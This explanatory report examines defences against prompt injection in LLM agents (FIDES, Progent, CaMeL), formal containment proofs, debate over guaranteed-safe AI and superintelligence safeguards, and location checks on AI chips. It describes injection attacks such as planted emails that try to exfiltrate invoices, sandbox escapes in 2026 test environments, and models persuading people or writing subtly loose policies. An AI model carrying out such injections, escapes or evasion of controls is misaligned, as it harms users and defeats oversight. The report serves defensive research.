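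It is hard to trace which part of the input led a model to a particular output, so the output takes the combined label of everything in the conversation. One untrusted email would then make the whole conversation untrusted and block many later actions. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text in a named container, called a variable, and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the task calls for a summary, a second, isolated model with no tools reads the text and puts its answer in another variable.

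A developer can also restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no. A single bit is too little information to carry a planted instruction, so the rules may allow the answer to influence an action.

### Progent: written permissions for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks what the agent is trying to do, without tracking where its data came from. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its use. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send a chat message only if the recipient is the user. Prohibitions override permissions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. When Progent blocks a call, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

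Writing rules by hand for every possible request would be impractical, so a model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that they allow nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Whoever sets up Progent can have a person review expansions, or have software approve or refuse them all. In tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

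### An email that asks for an invoice

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send her the summary in a chat. One message, apparently from a supplier, asks the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an address outside the company. Without a defence, the assistant may send the invoice to an attacker.

With FIDES, the planning model receives the names of the variables that hold the messages, but not their text. It has the isolated model summarise the messages and sends the summary to the user, who is allowed to read them all. The planted instruction may mislead the isolated model, but that model can't forward anything. If the planning model opens the message containing the instruction, the conversation becomes untrusted and the check blocks the forwarding call. The rule about readers would also block the call, unless the owner of the outside address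 was already permitted to read the invoice.

With Progent, the rules drafted from the request allow the assistant to read the morning's messages and send a chat message to the user. No rule covers forwarding, so the forwarding call fails. The planted message might lead the rule-writing model to propose a new rule, but the solver would identify it as an expansion and require approval.

Now suppose the user works in accounts and asks the assistant to handle suppliers' requests. She may want it to forward an invoice, using details that appear only in the email to decide which invoice to send and where. A strict FIDES rule would block this because untrusted text would determine the action. A developer could instead let a yes-or-no answer to "does this message ask for an invoice?" trigger the action, provided the address comes from the company's own list of suppliers. An attacker could still cause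 the assistant to send an invoice, but only to a known supplier.

With Progent, the user might have to approve the new permission and notice that the address is wrong, which would bring back human judgment and approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem for such systems to be tasks in which untrusted data has to determine an action.

### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. It plants instructions in the data the agent reads, then records how often the agent carries them out.

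In Shi and colleagues' test, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was both the agent and the rule-writer. To simulate a careless user, the researchers had software approve every expansion. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing in this test, and the result depended partly on the rule-writing model resisting the attacks.

When the researchers drafted the rules before the agent read anything untrusted and left them unchanged, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate was 0%, although a reviewer in a security experiment is probably more alert than an ordinary user. Progent also helped when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4, which was already harder to fool, reducing the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

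Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in both roles. They ran eight tasks from each of three settings, three times each. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then tried to fool the rule-writing model with an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a necessary, already authorised step. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, possibly because the milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent. A single handwritten attack is a much weaker test than the one Nasr and colleagues applied to the twelve other defences.

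In this replication, the protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and made each task require about 15 times as many model calls.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent without checks and none against FIDES with its checks on. However, they labeled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so the result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right.

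The researchers also measured the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 42% when the ordinary agent had to pass the checks. The variables and the isolated model in FIDES raised it to 50%.

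Better models can complete more tasks under these rules. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. But in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. The rules are designed to block many of these tasks, so a better model can't complete them unless the rules change.

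Later tests by a team with a competing system produced much worse results. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences with 2026 models, mostly on other benchmarks. On the PASB benchmark, the most effective group of attacks succeeded against Progent 62.5–80% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 85–97.5% without a defence. On another benchmark, WASP, attacks succeeded more often against FIDES than against an undefended agent.

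The team had an interest in showing its own system was better, and the WASP result may reflect a poor fit between FIDES and that benchmark. Still, a fixed check stops only the actions its rules prohibit, so a low attack rate with one set of rules and tools is weak evidence about the rate with another.

### Agents with narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They propose giving agents narrower jobs, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs:

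| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker may still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker controls the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | The content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
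| Dual model | One model plans without reading outside data; another reads it but has no tools | The text that the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task before it reads outside data | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's prompt into a query, then removes the prompt | The query, but not how the model words the reply |

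For example, a company may want an agent to find this month's invoices among its files and email them to the accounts department. Under the map-reduce pattern, an isolated model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An instruction planted in a file can cause that file to be included by mistake, but it can't make the agent send other files or change the recipient.

FIDES builds on the dual-model pattern. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses the code-then-execute pattern. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. Li and colleagues, who used newer models, measured attack success rates of 0.3% to 36% against CaMeL on the same benchmark.

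A fixed plan would protect the email assistant in the first invoice example, because a planted message could not add a forwarding step. But if the user asks for a reply to the supplier, the plan already includes an email to that address. A planted instruction could then make the model include confidential details from other messages, perhaps invisibly. Even a careful user might miss this when checking the draft. FIDES's rule about readers could block the reply, because the supplier isn't a permitted reader of those messages.

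### What the guarantee depends on

The checks in FIDES are only as reliable as the labels that data receives when it enters the system. Most systems of this kind trust whatever the user types, but a user may paste in text from an attacker's website. A company might also choose to trust email from a known supplier, whose account an attacker could have taken over. Narisetty and colleagues add that the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. This breaks the principle of fail-safe defaults.

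**Rules written by a model.** *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because planted text in a tool's reply could lead the rule-writing model to loosen the rules. The solver now catches such changes, but it can only compare new rules with old ones. If the first draft is too broad, perhaps because the user's request was vague, every later set of rules can be too broad without breaking the guarantee. A company can reduce this risk by adding permanent prohibitions that the model can't override, such as a ban on payments to new accounts, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

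Progent also has to intercept every tool call. It can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, which requires no change to the agent's code, but calls to tools built into the agent may bypass the proxy. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's code.

**Leaks through the agent's choices.** FIDES can stop an agent from sending a confidential document to an outsider, but the agent's visible actions may still reveal something about its contents. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential memo and books a flight only if the memo approves a merger. Anyone who can see the booking learns the decision, although no text from the memo has left the company.

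Each visible choice between two actions can reveal one bit, so about 20 such choices could reveal a six-digit code. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent these leaks, because that would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent reads something secret. CaMeL's creators demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system.

A planted instruction can succeed without causing a forbidden tool call. For example, text on a web page might lead a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several that the user would accept. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, along with attacks that change only the agent's written answers. Costa and colleagues likewise did not count an attack as a successful injection if it only altered text.

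Such text can still cause serious harm if a person acts on it. In the invoice example, the planted message could make the isolated model write in its summary that the supplier has a new bank account. Sending the summary to the user would break no rule, and she might then pay the attacker herself.

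## A machine-checked proof about what an agent's software will let through

Systems such as FIDES and Progent use ordinary software to check each tool call, and a bug in that software could let a forbidden call through. Testing can't rule out such bugs. Moon and Varshney instead proved mathematically that the software between a model and the outside world carries out only the actions that a written policy permits, and had a computer check every step of the proof. They call this approach containment verification.

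The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions. The researchers gave the checking program (the verifier) code in which the function that gets the model's next action specifies only the type of answer it returns. The verifier must therefore account for every action of that type at every moment. Even a malicious and very capable model can only return actions that the proof already covers, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve.

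### An agent with three actions

Suppose an agent can ask to read a file, write a file or contact a host (another computer on the network). Its owner keeps a list of two permitted hosts, "packages" and "tickets". The policy is that the agent only ever contacts hosts that were on the list at the start.

The developer first writes a simple design for the software that handles these requests:

- **Read.** Return the file's contents.
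- **Write.** Change the file, unless it is the file that holds the list.
- **Contact.** Connect if the host is on the list. Otherwise do nothing and record a refusal.

To prove that the design is safe, the developer shows that the list is correct at the start and that no single step can change it or contact a host not on it. The policy then holds after any number of steps, in any order. Testing could not establish this, because there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten actions even if all files and hosts are treated as the same.

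Without the exception in the rule for writing, the agent could add a host to the list and then contact that host. A reviewer might approve both actions, since the first only edits a file and the second only contacts a listed host. But the proof would fail at the write step, because a write could change the list.

The real program is more complicated than the design. For instance, it may store the list in a different form or retry failed connections. The second half of the proof shows that each step the program can take matches a step in the design. Suppose a programmer made the program check only whether a host's name begins with a permitted name, such as "tickets". The program would then connect to a host called "tickets2", which the design would refuse. That step has no match in the design, so the verifier would reject the proof.

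### The theorem in symbols

Each step has four parts. The software is in state s, the model chooses action a, the software produces a boundary event e, and the state becomes s′. A boundary event is whatever the software does to the outside world, such as opening a connection. A refusal also counts as an event, but one with no outside effect. The policy

Π(s, a, e, s′)

is true if the step is allowed. In the example, it is false only when e is a connection to a host that was not on the original list.

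Let M stand for the design and I for the program (the implementation). The theorem has two assumptions:

1. **The design is safe for every sequence of actions.** For any actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, every step i of the design satisfies Π_M(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁).
2. **The program matches the design.** The two start in matching states. From any pair of matching states, whenever the program can take a step with action a, the design can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state. If the design's step obeys Π_M, the program's step obeys Π_I.

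It follows that every step of the program satisfies Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), whatever the model does.

The proof takes any run of the program and feeds the same actions to the design. By the second assumption, the design can follow the program step by step. The first assumption covers all sequences of actions, so every step of the design obeys its policy. By the last part of the second assumption, the same is true of the program. This general argument is short, and most of the work is in proving the two assumptions for a particular piece of software.

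### PocketFlow and a proof written by AI

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny can also translate verified code into Python, the language PocketFlow runs in. Their version accepts four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read only files in its workspace folder, call only tools on a list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

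Such proofs have been rare because experts usually wrote them by hand. Here Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored PocketFlow's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification (the design and its policy) and the proof, revising the proof when Dafny rejected it. Dafny eventually accepted every proof in four runs, which covered one agent that reads files and another that retrieves documents. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. When the researchers gave the translated program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones.

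Dafny checks the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning in it. But it doesn't check whether the specification is worth proving. A model that has seen the program may write a specification that only describes what the program already does, which would be true even if the program were unsafe.

To prevent this, Moon and Varshney set up an information barrier. The model wrote the safety property from a description of the interface and a template, without access to the program's code. Each specification then had to pass three tests:

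1. Dafny can read it and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
2. Verification fails when the researchers' software removes most of the proof's content. If a gutted proof still passes, the specification demands too little.
3. Verification fails when a model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof.

These tests missed a rule that checked nothing. The second agent could read only documents on a permitted list. The template had a place to record tool calls but none for documents. Behind the barrier, Claude recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule about permitted tools in effect covered documents. When the researchers removed the barrier for comparison, Claude noticed the mismatch and left the record of tool calls empty. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the list" was then true because there were no recorded calls. Dafny accepted the proof, and all three tests passed.

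Moon and Varshney propose also testing whether each rule applies to at least one step the program can take. The barrier helped in this case, but two small agents aren't enough to establish how often it would help in general.

A rule can also apply to real steps and still be wrong. In the PocketFlow proof, a file counts as inside the workspace if its path starts with the workspace's path. If this is a plain text comparison, a path could start correctly and then use ".." to go up a folder and out of the workspace. Unless other code simplified the path first, the agent could read a file outside the workspace and the proof would still be valid.

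### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem covers only what passes through the checked interface. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. This is the principle of complete mediation again, and the theorem does not prove it.

Suppose the three-action agent opens documents with a program that downloads any images they contain. Those downloads don't use the "contact" action, so the agent can reach a host outside the list even though the proof is correct. The developer can prevent this by running everything in a sandbox whose only exit is the verified software. The guarantee then also depends on the sandbox and its kernel, and a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail could break it.

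Such a proof would probably not have prevented the 2026 incidents in test environments. At Anthropic, the open connection was outside any checked interface. OpenAI's models had permission to contact the package service and got out through a flaw in it. In the toy example, a proof that the agent contacts only "packages" and "tickets" does little good if the agent can make "packages" contact other destinations.

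The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", the policy can specify very little about what the command will do, and the proof is almost worthless. Coding agents need such an action, so a sandbox has to provide most of their protection. An assistant that manages a calendar through five well-defined tools is better suited to this method. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried it on larger frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

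The trusted base is smaller than for most agents, but it is not empty:

| What has to be right | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The policy | The list includes a host that passes data on to strangers |
| The match between recorded events and real ones | The software never records contacts, so the rule about them never applies |
| Effect exclusivity | A document viewer opens its own connection |
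| The code that turns the model's text into an action | It passes on something that is not one of the permitted types |
| Dafny's verifier and translator | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Python, the operating system and the hardware | A kernel flaw gives the agent direct network access |

The model, its training and its instructions are not in the trusted base. The proof does not cover timing or interactions between programs running at the same time, either of which might leak information.

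Even a correct list of hosts doesn't control what the agent sends to them. The three-action agent could read a confidential file and send it to "tickets". A stricter policy could record in the state s whether the agent has read a confidential file, and forbid all contact afterwards. This is a cruder version of the labels in FIDES, and it would block some legitimate work.

No policy of this kind can check whether an agent's report is true. The rules cover the type of action, its target and the current state, and Moon and Varshney exclude properties that depend on meaning, such as truthfulness and manipulation. An agent could therefore obey a proved policy and still pass on an attacker's bank details, as in the invoice example.

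### The proposal for safety by proof

Containment verification is a narrow form of an older and more ambitious idea. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
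- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects
- a **verifier**, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee could be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The case for the proposal starts with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but later engineers used better theory to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

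Critics doubt that anyone can define harm or model the world well enough to support such a guarantee. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argued that checking a specification for an agent in the physical world would require a complete physical model of that world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise, though they cite theoretical proposals for both.

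In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but they had no proof that it would reach the ground safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

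In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small AI model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Containment verification avoids this difficulty by proving nothing about the model. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that it fits reality, and would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

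Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be inexact as long as it doesn't rule out anything that can really happen. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a safety proof if the prediction is correct. If sensors show a higher temperature, the system can switch to a simpler, more cautious controller.

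The disagreement is clearest over machines that make DNA. Both critics argue that proving each DNA sequence safe for people is far beyond current biology. Dickson attributes that aim to Dalrymple and colleagues, and Hatfield-Dodds attributes it to an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Dickson points out that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro, who co-wrote both papers, replied in a comment on Ammann's article that a biosafety board would choose the permitted sequences, and that the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else.

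Omohundro's version is much more feasible because, like the toy example, it replaces a definition of harm with a list. But the board still has to make the difficult judgment of what is safe to list, and the machine will refuse any new sequence, however useful, until the board approves it.

Ammann also accepts that the approach is more limited than the proposal's name suggests. It suits areas that science understands well, such as electricity grids, and is unlikely to produce a safe chatbot. Hatfield-Dodds replied that supporters describe closed, well-understood areas when they discuss feasibility, but general AI when they explain why the work matters. That criticism is fair, since many of the dangers that motivate the proposal involve people, whom nobody can model in this way. Hatfield-Dodds' other complaint, that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, is weaker, because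 a proof depends on assumptions about the world and monitoring can reveal when one fails.

For AI systems that might manipulate their users, Ammann suggests proving that an answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only whether to give the answer or withhold it, so it could convey at most one bit of its own choosing. This would work for some problems in mathematics and engineering, but most requests, such as those for an essay or a business plan, have many acceptable answers.

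### Safeguards against a superintelligent agent

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that reliable safeguards are feasible, because even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They don't claim that perfect containment is possible.

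They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. At first AIvan can only find stored keys, but by the end it can invent new physics. The defenders respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment against radio signals and adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a list of random bits as long as the message, which they use once. If m is the message and k the pad, the encrypted text is

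c = m ⊕ k

where ⊕ flips each bit of m for which the matching bit of k is 1. For every possible message of that length, some pad would produce the same c, so AIvan learns nothing from c except the length, however intelligent it is. Most other encryption relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a superintelligence might find a way.

AIvan could still persuade someone to hand over the pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that a rule can require several people to act together. If each of three people has an independent 10% chance of giving in, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. But an argument that persuades one person may persuade the others too, and AIvan may be able to try again.

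*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, argues that people have already defeated many of the safeguards the report recommends. The Stuxnet malware, for instance, reached computers that had no internet connection. The commentary also expresses doubt that society could protect enough weapons, power stations and other infrastructure before AI became dangerous. But it argues that hardening has a major advantage, because hardened infrastructure would resist an attack by anyone's AI, including one a criminal had downloaded.

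Stuxnet got in because the computers were less isolated than their operators believed, not because it broke a law of physics. The RAND hypothesis therefore has the same weakness as a containment proof, because a real system may not meet the conditions under which the limit applies. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect their safeguards mainly to delay an attacker and make detection more likely, so people would still have to notice the attack and respond.

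### What cheaper proofs change

The 2016 paper's objection was that experts had to write proofs by hand and redo them whenever the software changed. AI has weakened that objection. If a model can repair a proof and Dafny can check it in seconds, a developer can realistically verify an agent's software after every update. The same tools could produce verified versions of the proxies and other components that sandboxes depend on. The seL4 kernel is already verified, though its proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

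The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched, because of this progress. It stopped selecting a team for one part of the programme and widened another to include software and hardware verification (ARIA, 2025). The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, now names cybersecurity as the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes tools with which "fleets of AI agents" would produce verified software. As evidence of what agents can do, it cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

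Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Reducing the work of writing proofs doesn't make harm easier to define, and it doesn't close a connection that nobody knows about. If models write specifications faster than people can read them, reviewers may also start to approve them without a close look, as they already do with shell commands. A dishonest model could then write a policy that is slightly too loose and prove, correctly, that the software obeys it.

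Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the policy short and having people write it. A person can check a list of ten permitted hosts in a few minutes, and no one has to read the model's proof, however long it is.

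## Verifying where AI chips are

A proof about an agent's software protects only computers whose owners choose to run that software, but governments also want some control over computers whose owners would rather not be controlled. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly because developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run frontier models.

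The restrictions rely heavily on people noticing problems. A seller has to recognise that a customer is a front for a banned buyer, or an official has to learn that a shipment went to the wrong country. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that the rules assume someone can detect diversion through third countries but provide no way to do so. If chips could provide proof of their location, officials could discover diversion without a tip-off.

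### Evidence of smuggling

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He called the supply chain "very complicated", because Nvidia sells chips to other companies that build the computers (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)).

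The hearings did not establish how many chips reached China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers this the most important open question. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing them on.

Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singapore company became its owner. The ownership change came three weeks after the US banned AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Megaspeed had no customers and very little money but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. These warning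 signs could help only if somebody noticed them and acted.

Other cases suggest that the problem extends beyond one company. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The US Commerce Department has also restricted seven Asian firms, as Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*.

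### Measuring distance by delay

A server can limit how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, outline a version that uses servers around the world. The exchange resembles a login with a security key, with a clock added:

1. **Challenge.** A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a long random number and starts timing.
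2. **Signature.** The chip signs the number with a private key that never leaves it.
3. **Reply.** The chip sends the signature back, and the server stops the clock.
4. **Check.** The server verifies the signature with the chip's public key and works out the greatest distance the message could have travelled.

If t is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed, the distance d to the chip satisfies

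d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so in 10 milliseconds a signal can cover at most 3,000 km. Since it has to go there and back, the key is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

The fibre figure is a good estimate for an honest owner, but a smuggler could use radio links, which carry signals through air at almost the speed of light. A server that has to withstand cheating should therefore use 1,500 km.

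The chip spends part of the 10 milliseconds computing the signature. If that takes 2 milliseconds, the server could subtract them and lower the limit to 1,200 km. But if a smuggler made the chip sign in 1 millisecond, the server would underestimate the greatest possible distance by 150 km. Ignoring the signing time gives a looser limit that nobody can exploit.

The time limit needed to rule out China depends on the server's distance from Chinese territory. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds. Delays from ordinary network equipment could make a chip miss that deadline even if it is in Hanoi.

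### Why a chip can seem farther away but not nearer

A chip's owner can easily delay a reply, for instance by sending it through another country, but the server would then calculate a larger distance, which wouldn't help a smuggler. To seem nearer, the chip would have to reply sooner, but it can't sign the random number before receiving it, and no signal travels faster than light.

A fast reply therefore proves that the key is nearby. A slow reply proves very little about location, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be in China or on a congested network in the same city as the server.

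Repeating the check helps to distinguish a chip delayed by congestion from one that is too far away. Suppose congestion makes a chip that is close enough miss the deadline one time in ten, independently each time. The chance that it misses five deadlines in a row is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. A chip that is too far away misses every deadline. Repeated attempts can eventually get past a human reviewer, but they don't help a smuggler pass this check.

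### What the calculation assumes

The calculation shows where the private key is, which may not be where the chip is. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. The smuggler could copy the key to a cheap computer in Singapore, have that computer answer the challenges, and run the chip in China.

A security key's owner normally wants to keep its secret safe, but a smuggler who owns an AI chip wants to extract its secret key and can take the chip to a laboratory to do so. If each chip has its own key and a specialist needs a week to extract one, extracting the keys from 10,000 chips would take almost 200 years of work. A software flaw that reveals every key at once would remove that obstacle.

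Scher and Thiergart also consider adding a second processor beside existing chips to answer the challenges. This could bring older chips into the system, but the maker would have to attach the processor so that nobody could remove it and leave it in Singapore. Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. As in nuclear inspections, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find.

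The servers must also be trustworthy and well placed. A server in California can't show that a chip is in Singapore rather than China, because China is closer to California than Singapore is. If smugglers control a server, they can make it report a shorter time or reveal the random number in advance. Requiring chips to reply to servers run by different organisations would make this harder.

Finally, the chip has to be online to reply. Some owners keep computers off the internet for security, and chips in storage or under repair don't reply either. If 1% of 100,000 chips are offline on a given day, investigators have to account for 1,000 missing replies, and 500 smuggled chips might not stand out.

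### Satellites and local transmitters

A phone finds its position, usually to within a few metres, by comparing when signals arrive from several satellites. An AI chip could do the same with a receiver, but the signals are too weak to reach most machines inside a data centre. The operator would need an antenna on the roof, and a dishonest operator could feed the receiver false signals.

Satellites can sign their signals digitally, which makes the signals hard to forge. A smuggler could still record genuine signals in Singapore and relay them to China. The relay adds a delay, but the receiver can detect it only with an accurate clock that the smuggler can't adjust.

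Local transmitters, such as mobile phone masts or special beacons, could work indoors. If the chip only repeats a code that a beacon broadcasts, the smuggler can relay that code too. A beacon can avoid this problem by sending a challenge and timing the signed reply, which is the delay method used over a short distance. A reply within 10 microseconds would show that the signing key is within 1.5 km of the beacon.

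| Method | Likely precision | How an owner might cheat | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to distant servers | Hundreds of kilometres or more | Extract the key | Slow or indirect network routes |
| Satellite positioning | Metres | Feed the receiver false or relayed signals | Needs an antenna with a view of the sky |
| Beacon that only broadcasts | Up to a few kilometres | Relay the signal or move the beacon | Needs equipment near each site |
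| Beacon that times signed replies | About a kilometre | Extract the key or move the beacon | Needs secure equipment near each site |

For export controls, the country a chip is in usually matters more than the building, so distant servers may locate chips precisely enough when the border is far away. Near a border, a timed beacon is more useful if someone can stop the owner from moving it with the chips.

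### What happens after a failed check

A location check alone is an automatic alarm, not a structural measure, because a chip that fails the check keeps working. Someone still has to investigate, and the chip may already be in a country where US officials have no power to seize it.

Congress could make the alarm more effective with a rule forbidding further sales to any buyer who can't account for its silent chips. This would follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, because officials would treat a silent chip as missing until its owner showed otherwise. The rule would block the next shipment without anyone having to suspect the buyer, though it wouldn't recover the chips already lost. A chip could also enforce the rule itself by shutting down after a failed check.

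Inspectors can check chips that are offline. If 5% of a company's chips are missing and inspectors ask to see 60 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the 60 is missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with a chip registry and random audits, and adding location features to the hardware later. Inspectors could then check those features for tampering.

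Neither inspections nor location checks show who is using a chip. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, citing reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Those chips would pass every location check. On 16 November, the US addressed this with a separate rule that bars China from renting large quantities of chips it is not allowed to buy. Enforcing the rule requires knowing who the customers are, which a front company can hide.

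### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination. It was not yet law on 5 December 2026, but its prospects had improved. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add the Act and two other bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

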